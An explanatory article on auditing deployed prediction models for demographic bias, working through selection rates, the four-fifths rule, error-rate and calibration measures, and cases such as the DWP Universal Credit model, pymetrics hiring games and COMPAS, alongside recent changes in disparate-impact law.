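# Measuring demographic bias in the predictions of deployed AI models

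## What can be learned from a model's outputs

Lenders, employers, courts and government agencies use AI models to make predictions about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a defendant will reoffend, or whether a benefit claim is fraudulent. These models learn from past cases to make predictions from recorded facts about a person. A model shows demographic bias when it puts people of one race, sex, age band or other group at a disadvantage that the task does not warrant. An auditor can look for such bias using only the model's outputs, by sorting its predictions by group and comparing them across groups and, where the outcomes are known, with what happened.

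### The prediction log

The software around a deployed model can record each case the model handles in a table called the prediction log. The data software company Databricks documents a typical layout, with one row per request and columns for the time, the model's inputs, its prediction and, optionally, the true outcome.

For a bias check, each row in a table of predictions should hold the model's score (say, an estimated 0.72 chance of repayment), the decision that followed, the time, the model version, and, if known, the person's group and the later outcome. The version matters because operators replace their models, and figures that combine an old model with its successor don't accurately describe either one. The group and outcome columns often stay empty. In a worked example from Databricks, the outcome column starts out blank because the true answers may arrive later. Operators can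 store group membership for checking without feeding it to the model. A sample row from Arize, which sells monitoring software, has "female" in a column of tags, separate from the features that go into the model.

Lawmakers are starting to require logs, but the rules don't fully cover what a bias check needs. From 2 December 2027, *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act will require systems in listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, to record events automatically. It does not specifically require them to record the score, the person's group or the eventual outcome. Organisations that use such systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, but many outcomes take longer than that to appear. California has a stricter rule for employers, who must keep data "resulting from" an automated system's use for four years, according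 to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025).

### How a check runs

The analyst splits the log by group, computes the same rate for each group, and compares the rates as a difference or a ratio. The analyst then judges whether the gap is large and certain enough to matter, and investigates what causes it.

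*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), published by the United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), assesses the fairness of a model in live use. People who newly claim Universal Credit, the country's main welfare benefit, can ask for an advance payment. The model scores each request for fraud risk, and a member of staff reviews the high-risk ones and decides whether to pay. The assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025, with one chosen at random for each person who made several. DWP wanted to split the data by the characteristics that equality law protects, but could use only age because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional questions about the others. It also split the data by nationality, reported illness and whether the claim came from a couple.

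The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) computed two rates for each group: the share of requests that the model flagged as high risk, and the share of flagged requests that staff refused. It divided each rate by that of the largest comparable group, tested whether the ratio could be due to chance, and called the ratio notable if it fell outside the range 0.80 to 1.25. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older group's flagged requests only 0.58 times as often. The model flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and staff refused the two groups' flagged requests about equally often (a ratio of 0.97). DWP decided to retrain the model to reduce the age and nationality gaps, but kept it in use and judged the concern about discrimination to be minimal.

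The first three steps are close to mechanical, but the fourth depends on a chosen rule, and DWP's rule has an odd result. The model flagged couples 0.83 times as often as single claimants, and staff upheld flags on couples only 0.24 times as often as flags on single claimants. DWP counted this as consistent because both ratios are below 1. Yet the gap in how often flags were right is wider here than the gap for the 55 to 65 age group, which DWP said needed attention.

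The last step usually requires more than the log. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, took up concerns about nationality and the same model. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that DWP showed IMA staff classified information, that this satisfied them that "nationality, or similar" was not a risk factor in the model, and that they closed the matter. This finding concerns the model's inputs. It does not by itself explain the ratio of 2.27, because other inputs that differ on average between two groups can also produce a gap.

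### Outputs, training data and internals

Few outsiders get the access that the IMA had. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares what an auditor can learn from different kinds of access. Training data, the past cases from which the model learned, can reveal that a group is scarce or badly recorded. But it is not enough to determine how the model behaves, because developers can build very different models from the same data, depending on the design and settings. A description of the training procedure is not enough either. Because auditors can only learn how the model behaves from the finished model, Cen and Alur argue that they should all have at least black-box access, which means submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. They liken this to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with full access could also inspect every part.

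A log contains a model's outputs for people who actually applied, while black-box access lets the auditor choose the inputs, including cases that have never arisen. According to Cen and Alur, New York City's law on automated hiring tools relies on the first kind of evidence, requiring the yearly bias audit to use historical data from the tool's actual use unless there is too little of it.

Examining a model's internals can reveal things that an output test misses. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) examined language models on credit-scoring and judicial tasks. Its method, which works on the models' internals, indicated substantial bias for most models, while the standard output test often suggested little. On the credit task, however, the paper also found the bias in the outputs when it signalled gender through masculine and feminine names instead of stating it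 outright, so part of the shortfall came from the particular output test used. Other limits would remain even with a better output test. Cen and Alur note that outputs cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they worked with care. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that access to internals and development records allows substantially more scrutiny.

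Most people who want to check a model cannot see its internals. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, write that a company's own teams typically see everything, while outside researchers and users see only inputs and outputs. They add that AI companies are disclosing less as competition grows. A company can refuse access on grounds of trade secrecy, privacy or security. A bank or employer that licenses a model from a vendor often cannot see the internals either, although it has the log of its own cases, which an outside researcher lacks. DWP withheld even the name and version number of its model from the official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier fairness analysis, from February 2024, came out only through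 a freedom of information request.

### Disparity, bias and unlawful discrimination

That headline uses "bias" where DWP wrote "disparity". *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, went further and called the model "riddled with algorithmic bias". A disparity is a difference between groups in some measured quantity, whatever its cause, and anyone with the log can compute it. Calling it bias adds the claim that the difference reflects an unwarranted disadvantage. Unlawful discrimination is a legal finding that depends on the jurisdiction.

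A disparity can exist without bias. The textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* describes graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall acceptance rate than men. Women tended to apply to programmes that rejected most applicants, but within programmes they did better than men. In a hypothetical example, an easy programme accepts 60% of its 800 male applicants and 65% of its 200 female applicants, while a hard programme accepts 20% of its 200 male applicants and 25% of its 800 female applicants. Overall, 520 of the 1,000 men get in but only 330 of the 1,000 women, although women have the higher acceptance rate in both programmes.

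Equal overall rates can hide bias through the same arithmetic. Suppose the university closes the gap by cutting the number of men it admits to 330 as well, accepting 37.5% of them in the easy programme and 15% in the hard one. The overall rates now match, but men are much less likely than women to be admitted to either programme. This reasoning depends on the choice of programme being a fair explanation for differences in overall rates. Someone who believes that schools steer girls away from the subjects with more places would still see a problem, but one that starts outside the admissions office.

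*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) sets out the British rules on discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of reaching a legitimate aim. Sargeant and Magnusson write that a statistical disparity may be a reason to investigate, but that it carries little legal weight until someone has considered the context and any true differences between the groups. A lender that turned people down for owning an Android phone might be acting unfairly, but it would not break British discrimination law, because neither income nor spending habits are protected.

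A statistically accurate distinction can still be unlawful. The European Court of Justice stopped insurers from setting premiums by sex, even though actuarial data supported the practice, but British law lets financial firms price risk by age. Sargeant and Magnusson also describe a Finnish case in which a bank scored online shoppers by how common bad credit records were among people of their sex, age, first language and place of residence. The bank never asked about income. It refused credit to one man who would have received it if he had been a woman. The tribunal found discrimination and ordered the bank to stop.

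### The loan example

A hypothetical lender has a log of 2,000 decisions, one for each of 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. A model scores each applicant's chance of repaying, and the lender approves everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, called the threshold. Approval is the positive prediction, meaning a prediction that the applicant will repay.

In group A, 600 people would repay if they got the loan. The model approves 600 people, of whom 480 repay. In group B, 400 would repay, and the model approves 400, of whom 320 repay. Assume for now that we know whether each person would repay, including the people the lender turned away, whose repayment no real lender could observe.

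A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question. Here it is 60% in A and 40% in B. In A, 480 of the 600 approved applicants repay and 120 default. Since 600 people in A would have repaid, the model refused 120 of them. The other 280 people it refused would have defaulted.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives: approved, would repay | 480 | 320 |
| False positives: approved, would not repay | 120 | 80 |
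| False negatives: refused, would repay | 120 | 80 |
| True negatives: refused, would not repay | 280 | 520 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All the group comparisons of yes-or-no decisions are calculated from these four cells and differ in which cells they divide by which. The counts in the cells depend on both the model and the threshold, so the lender can change every count by moving the threshold, without changing the model. Raising it turns some false positives into true negatives, which saves the lender money, and some true positives into false negatives, which denies loans to borrowers who would have repaid.

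The lender approves 200 more people in A than in B, and 200 more people in A would repay. The approval gap counts as bias under some fairness measures but not under others, because only some of them take repayment into account.

A loan benefits the person who gets it, so the error that most plainly harms an applicant is the false negative, in which someone who would have repaid is refused. There are 120 such people in A and 80 in B. False positives mainly cost the lender, though they may also harm borrowers who end up with debts they cannot repay. In fraud or crime prediction, a positive prediction is a burden, so the harmful error is the false positive, in which an honest claimant comes under suspicion or a court treats a defendant who would never have reoffended as dangerous. The size of the harm varies widely. Claimants whom DWP's model flagged and whom staff then approved waited a median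 of one extra day for their money, whereas a defendant with a wrong score may stay in jail. An auditor who applies a measure from lending to fraud detection has to swap false negatives and false positives first, or the measure will capture harm to the institution instead of harm to the person.

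## Comparing how often each group is selected

The simplest comparison needs only the model's decisions and each person's group. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable output, such as a loan or an interview. Demographic parity means that every group has the same selection rate. With Ŷ = 1 for the favourable output and G for the group, the condition for two groups is:

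P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

In the loan example, the lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, so the lender's decisions don't satisfy demographic parity.

Analysts report the gap as a difference, here 20 percentage points, or as an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Group B's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. An employer that selects 3% of one group and 2% of another has the same ratio, although the difference is only one percentage point.

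The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. DWP's ratio of 2.80 for claimants aged 55 to 65 compares how often its model flagged people. For example, if the flag rates had been 14% and 5%, DWP could instead have compared the shares who were not flagged, 86% and 95%, and reported a ratio of 0.91.

### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

US employers have a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. Adverse impact is the legal term for a selection rate low enough to need justifying. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four federal agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion that argues against them.

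The lender's ratio of 0.67 is well below the 0.8 threshold. The lender could reach it by approving 480 people in group B, 80 more than it does now, or by approving only 500 people in group A, which would help nobody in group B.

A low ratio can also be luck. If the lender had seen only ten applicants from each group and approved six and four, the ratio would still be 0.67, but a different decision on one person in each group would have made the rates equal. The two-proportion z-test compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate:

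z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. In the loan example, p is 0.5, the square root is 0.0224, and z is 0.20 / 0.0224, or about 8.9. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. With ten applicants in each group, the same gap gives a z of only 0.89, which is not significant.

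In very large logs, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 500,000 people in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.5% give a z of about 5, although the impact ratio is 0.99 and few people would call the gap serious. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

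### The case for selection rates and the case against

Comparing selection rates requires no outcome data. The lender can compute them on the day it makes its decisions, without waiting to see who repays. An employer can compute them too, even though it rarely learns how well the people it turned down would have done the job. Outcome data, where it exists, may itself be biased. If a supervisor underrates staff from one group, any measure that relies on those ratings will make that group look less able than it is.

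The main objection to demographic parity is that it doesn't account for real differences between groups. A perfect model for the lender would approve everyone who would repay and nobody else, which means 600 people in group A and 400 in group B. The impact ratio would still be 0.67, so the model would fail the four-fifths rule.

Selection rates can also be equal when decisions are poor. If the lender approved 600 people in group B to match group A, at least 200 of them would default, because only 400 people in the group would repay. A careless lender could do worse by keeping the model for group A and choosing 600 people in group B by lottery. The selection rates would match, but about 360 borrowers in group B would default, compared with 120 in group A. Those borrowers would have debts they couldn't pay, and the lender's records would make group B look like a worse risk than it is.

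A gap in selection rates is stronger evidence of bias when there is little reason to expect the groups to differ in what the task requires. If good evidence shows that they do differ, the gap is mostly a reason to investigate further.

### Comparing people who are alike on legitimate factors

Conditional parity requires equal selection rates among people who are alike on a factor that the analyst accepts as a fair reason for different treatment. The comparison of men's and women's admission rates within each graduate programme at Berkeley tested for this.

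Suppose the lender's log also records income, and the approvals split like this:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 525 of 700 (75%) | 225 of 300 (75%) |
| Lower income | 75 of 300 (25%) | 175 of 700 (25%) |
| All applicants | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

Conditional parity holds because the lender approves 75% of higher-income applicants and 25% of lower-income applicants in both groups. The whole 20-point gap in overall approval rates comes from the larger share of higher-income applicants in group A.

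Whether this clears the lender depends on why the incomes differ. If employers have paid people in group B less for the same work, the lender's use of income passes that discrimination on, and a comparison within income bands does not show it. Income may still predict repayment well, and no calculation on the log can determine whether that should count for more than the past discrimination it reflects.

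The check becomes easier to pass as the analyst holds more factors constant. Most scoring models give the same score to any two people with identical inputs, so an analyst who compared only such people would find no gap in these models, even in one that used home addresses as a stand-in for race.

The Supreme Court dealt with a related problem in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. An analyst who compared only applicants who met the requirements would have missed this exclusion. The Court held that an employer must be able to show that such a requirement relates to job performance. That is a reasonable minimum standard for any factor in a conditional comparison, though income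 in the loan example could meet it and still reflect past discrimination.

### How pooling hid gaps at pymetrics

In hiring, the most obvious factor to hold constant is the job. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers, and found that combining the jobs made gaps disappear. This is the opposite of what happened at Berkeley, where combining the programmes created a gap.

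Applicants play 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics uses to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. Employers make the final decisions, but with an average of 2,404 applications per position they are unlikely to look at people the model did not recommend. The researchers treat those people as rejected.

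The data covers about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

Across all the applications combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, which is above 0.8. Researchers from pymetrics had published a similar result earlier.

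Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and found adverse impact on Black applicants at 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) and on Asian applicants at 47 of 883 (5.3%). Of the 1,746 positions in total, they excluded those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They also corrected for the number of tests, since with so many positions some would show adverse impact by chance. Without the correction, the shares are 17.6% and 8.5%.

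The affected positions drew 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group for each position, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

An invented case with two jobs shows how a serious gap can disappear:

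| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 0.83 |

The finance job fails the four-fifths rule, but pooling it with the warehouse job narrows the gap enough for the combined figure to pass. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a more extreme case, in which a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. If the warehouse model in the table recommended 800 Black applicants instead of 600, the pooled ratio would be exactly 1.00.

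Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* that they found roughly this kind of cancelling out. The study's counts fit dilution better. Cancelling on that scale would leave white applicants with a ratio of 0.75 for the warehouse job, but the study found adverse impact on white applicants at only 4 of 877 positions. Smaller advantages for Black applicants at some positions could still have offset part of the gap elsewhere.

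The pooled figures accurately describe the vendor's overall effect, but not what happens to someone who applies for a particular job. An employer who buys one model learns little from an average over hundreds of others.

The study does not establish what caused the gaps. The models never received applicants' names or race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before release. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She also points out that the models learn from each firm's current employees, who may not be diverse. A company can adjust a model on its training data and still see a gap among actual applicants, which is a good reason to check the log after release. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

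About 60% of applicants had no race on record, and the researchers did not try to estimate it. They expect their counts to be too low because they missed affected applicants and had to drop positions with too little data. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the direction of any bias in the impact ratios is less clear. Employers chose whether pymetrics could ask about race, and applicants chose whether to answer, so applicants with a recorded race may have scored differently from the rest.

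The impact ratio also depends on the cut-off, which here is 0.5. Some clients divide applicants into three or five bands instead of two. The researchers argue that this doesn't affect their results, which concern people below the cut-off. But an employer that interviews only the top band is in effect using a higher cut-off, where the ratio may be quite different. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and a cut-off passes 60% of one group and 50% of the other, for a ratio of 0.83. If the employer raises the cut-off until only 10% of the higher-scoring group passes, about 6.2% of the other group will pass, and the ratio will drop to 0.62.

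### When the same people are rejected everywhere

Selection rates describe one decision at a time, but people usually apply for several jobs. Suppose two employers each reject half their applicants. If their decisions are independent, a quarter of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both. If the employers use the same model, half will be, even though each employer's selection rate is the same as before.

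Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern among people who had applied to several positions through pymetrics. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4% (about 21 people) got no recommendations. The average position rejected 41.8% of applications, so if each position had rejected people independently at that rate, the expected share would be 0.418 to the tenth power, or about 0.02%. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, compared with about 3% by the same rough calculation. The study's more careful baseline uses the rejection rates of the positions people actually chose, and the observed share was higher than that baseline at every number of applications.

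One explanation is that the company stores applicants' game results and reuses them for 330 days when they apply again. Twelve of the games are the same for every position. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and got results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to positions related to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

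Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if the companies decided independently. This is weaker support than it seems, because Kline and colleagues wrote the applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so a weak candidate may fail everywhere even when every employer judges independently and well. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. The shared game results are still a plausible cause of much of the excess, but the study cannot separate their effect from that of real differences between applicants.

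### Selection rates in US law

*Griggs* established disparate-impact liability under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. This liability does not depend on the employer's intent and resembles the British rule on indirect discrimination. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

An applicant who sues must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact. A low impact ratio helps to show disparate impact but cannot decide the case. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how well the pymetrics scores predicted job performance, or whether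 a less discriminatory model was available.

The federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, so the researchers consider pooling jobs an improper or at least incomplete reading of them. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, seems to allow pooling in the yearly audit. The city's guidance describes a vendor giving an auditor data from multiple employers, and its worked example appears to merge all of it. A vendor with the two jobs in the table above could then report 0.83 without mentioning the finance job. Compliance is also weak, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

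The federal government has meanwhile turned against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing it a low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). That December the Justice Department removed it from the rules for organisations that receive federal money (National Law Review, *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations*, 2025).

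In an opinion on 9 June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. It mainly argues that employers who fear liability for a racial gap will make decisions by race to avoid the gap. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, which had no strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Under the opinion, disparate impact would matter only where it suggests intentional discrimination, and employers could defend a practice by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose.

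The pressure on employers depends largely on how hard it is to justify a selection method. If it costs more to show that a hiring model predicts job performance than to adjust its pass rates, some employers will adjust the rates. The opinion would remove that pressure by presuming that selection methods are related to the job. A vendor of hiring games might then need little more than a plausible explanation of why the games matter. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues for keeping the stricter rule. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, warns that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain.

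The opinion also seems inconsistent. Under its reasoning, even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance, yet an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective method with a smaller impact. An employer could seemingly be at fault whether it switched to such a method to reduce the gap or refused to switch.

In July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, deleted references to the guidelines from its regulations. In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines and, according to the National Law Review, projected final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw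 Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but no news of a final rule had appeared by early December.

Lending rules have changed too, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has cut back Regulation B, which implements the federal law against credit discrimination. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued to overturn the change. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Rouzer (2026), writing for one of the organisations that represent the plaintiffs, says in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the change eliminates or narrows three longstanding protections.

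Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the June opinion leaves Title VII unchanged and that applicants can still sue. HR Dive reports that one group of applicants is already suing Workday, a software company, alleging that its hiring tools discriminate.

States can also make their own rules on disparate impact. New Jersey has adopted one, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association says the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

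## Comparing errors and the meaning of a score

A selection rate covers everyone in a group, whether or not they would repay. Once the log contains outcomes, an analyst can narrow the comparison to people who would repay, people who would default, people the lender approved, or people with the same score. The same decisions can look fair in one comparison and unfair in another.

### Four comparisons that use outcomes

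Equal opportunity compares people who have the outcome in question. Among applicants who would repay, the lender should approve the same share in every group. This share is the true positive rate. With Y = 1 for people who would repay, the condition is:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

In the loan example, the lender approves 480 of the 600 people in group A who would repay and 320 of the 400 in group B who would. Both rates are 80%, so the decisions satisfy equal opportunity.

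Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would default (Y = 0). The false positive rate, which is the share of these people the lender approves, is 120 out of 400 in group A (30%) and 80 out of 600 in group B (13.3%), so the decisions don't satisfy equalized odds. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed both measures, with equal opportunity as the weaker one for cases where one outcome is clearly desirable. A lender might accept the weaker measure, but a court could not, because it ignores false positives, which are the errors that most harm defendants.

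Predictive parity conditions on the decision instead of the outcome. It requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. Here, 480 of 600 repay in group A and 320 of 400 in group B, which is 80% in both.

| Measure | People compared | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | All applicants | 60% approved | 40% approved | Fails (0.67) |
| Equal opportunity | Those who would repay | 80% approved | 80% approved | Passes |
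| Equalized odds | Those who would repay, and separately those who would default | 80% and 30% approved | 80% and 13.3% approved | Fails |
| Predictive parity | Those approved | 80% repay | 80% repay | Passes |

The lender passes two tests and fails two, so an auditor who reports only one effectively chooses the verdict. A model that made no mistakes would fail only the impact ratio. When base rates differ, it is mathematically impossible for an imperfect model to pass all four tests.

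Calibration within groups compares people who received the same score. If S is the score, the condition for every value s is:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

Many analysts also want the frequency to match the score itself, so that 70% of people who score 0.7 repay. The four cells of the loan table can't show whether this holds, because they record only decisions. Suppose the model's scores take five values, and the lender's threshold is 0.6:

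| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 60 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 520 | 52 |

The top two rows add up to the approvals in the loan example, and the scores are calibrated in both groups. Unlike calibration, the other measures depend on the threshold. If the lender lowered the threshold to 0.5 and kept the same model and applicants, the share of approved applicants who repay would be 76% in group A and 79% in group B, and the true positive rates would be 88.3% and 82.5%. The lender would then fail predictive parity and equal opportunity as well.

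Calibration is a weak safeguard on its own. A model that gave everyone in group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B a score of 0.4 would be calibrated, since those are the groups' base rates, but the lender would approve all of group A and nobody in group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a less obvious version, in which a bank scores people only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants from poorer areas. This resembles redlining, an illegal practice with a long history in American lending.

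### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused a program called COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. The program, sold by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, mainly used it to help decide whom to release before trial.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, kept those from the pretrial stage, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although arrests are an imperfect record of crime. It treated any medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction that the person would reoffend, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in these scores.

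These are the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, with the first and last rows calculated from ProPublica's counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
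| Reoffended, among those rated low risk | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its case on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a higher-risk rating, and white defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low one. Both gaps violate equalized odds and disadvantage Black defendants.

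Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion and argued that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. About six in ten defendants of each race who received a higher-risk rating went on to reoffend, so the rating meant roughly the same for both. Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than white defendants at both risk levels, which does not suggest that COMPAS exaggerated their risk.

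Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates and inflated the false positives by counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the gap grew when only high scores were counted, and that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were three times as likely as white defendants who didn't reoffend to receive a high score. On base rates, it cited a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later outcome to get a higher score. But because this regression holds the later outcome constant, it refines the error-rate comparison without answering Northpointe's argument that the ratings should be judged by what they predict.

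ProPublica also misinterpreted the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite, since 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The ratio measures how much a rating changes the odds from the group's base rate, and the base rate was higher for Black defendants. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported a separate error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

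COMPAS did much worse on calibration between men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women who scored 7 were about as risky as men who scored 5. A judge who treated men's and women's scores alike would have detained some women while releasing riskier men. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women to avoid this. Northpointe also offered a version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

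### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. They usually recommend that decision makers estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone. For example, if a default costs the lender 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable only when the chance of repayment is above 60%, regardless of the applicant's group. A lender that required 70% from one group would hold that group to a stricter standard.

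Such a double standard affects people at the margin, whose scores are close to the threshold. Error rates also include people far from the threshold, who would get the same decision under either standard. Groups usually differ in how many such people they contain, so their error rates usually differ even when the threshold is the same. Economists call this problem inframarginality.

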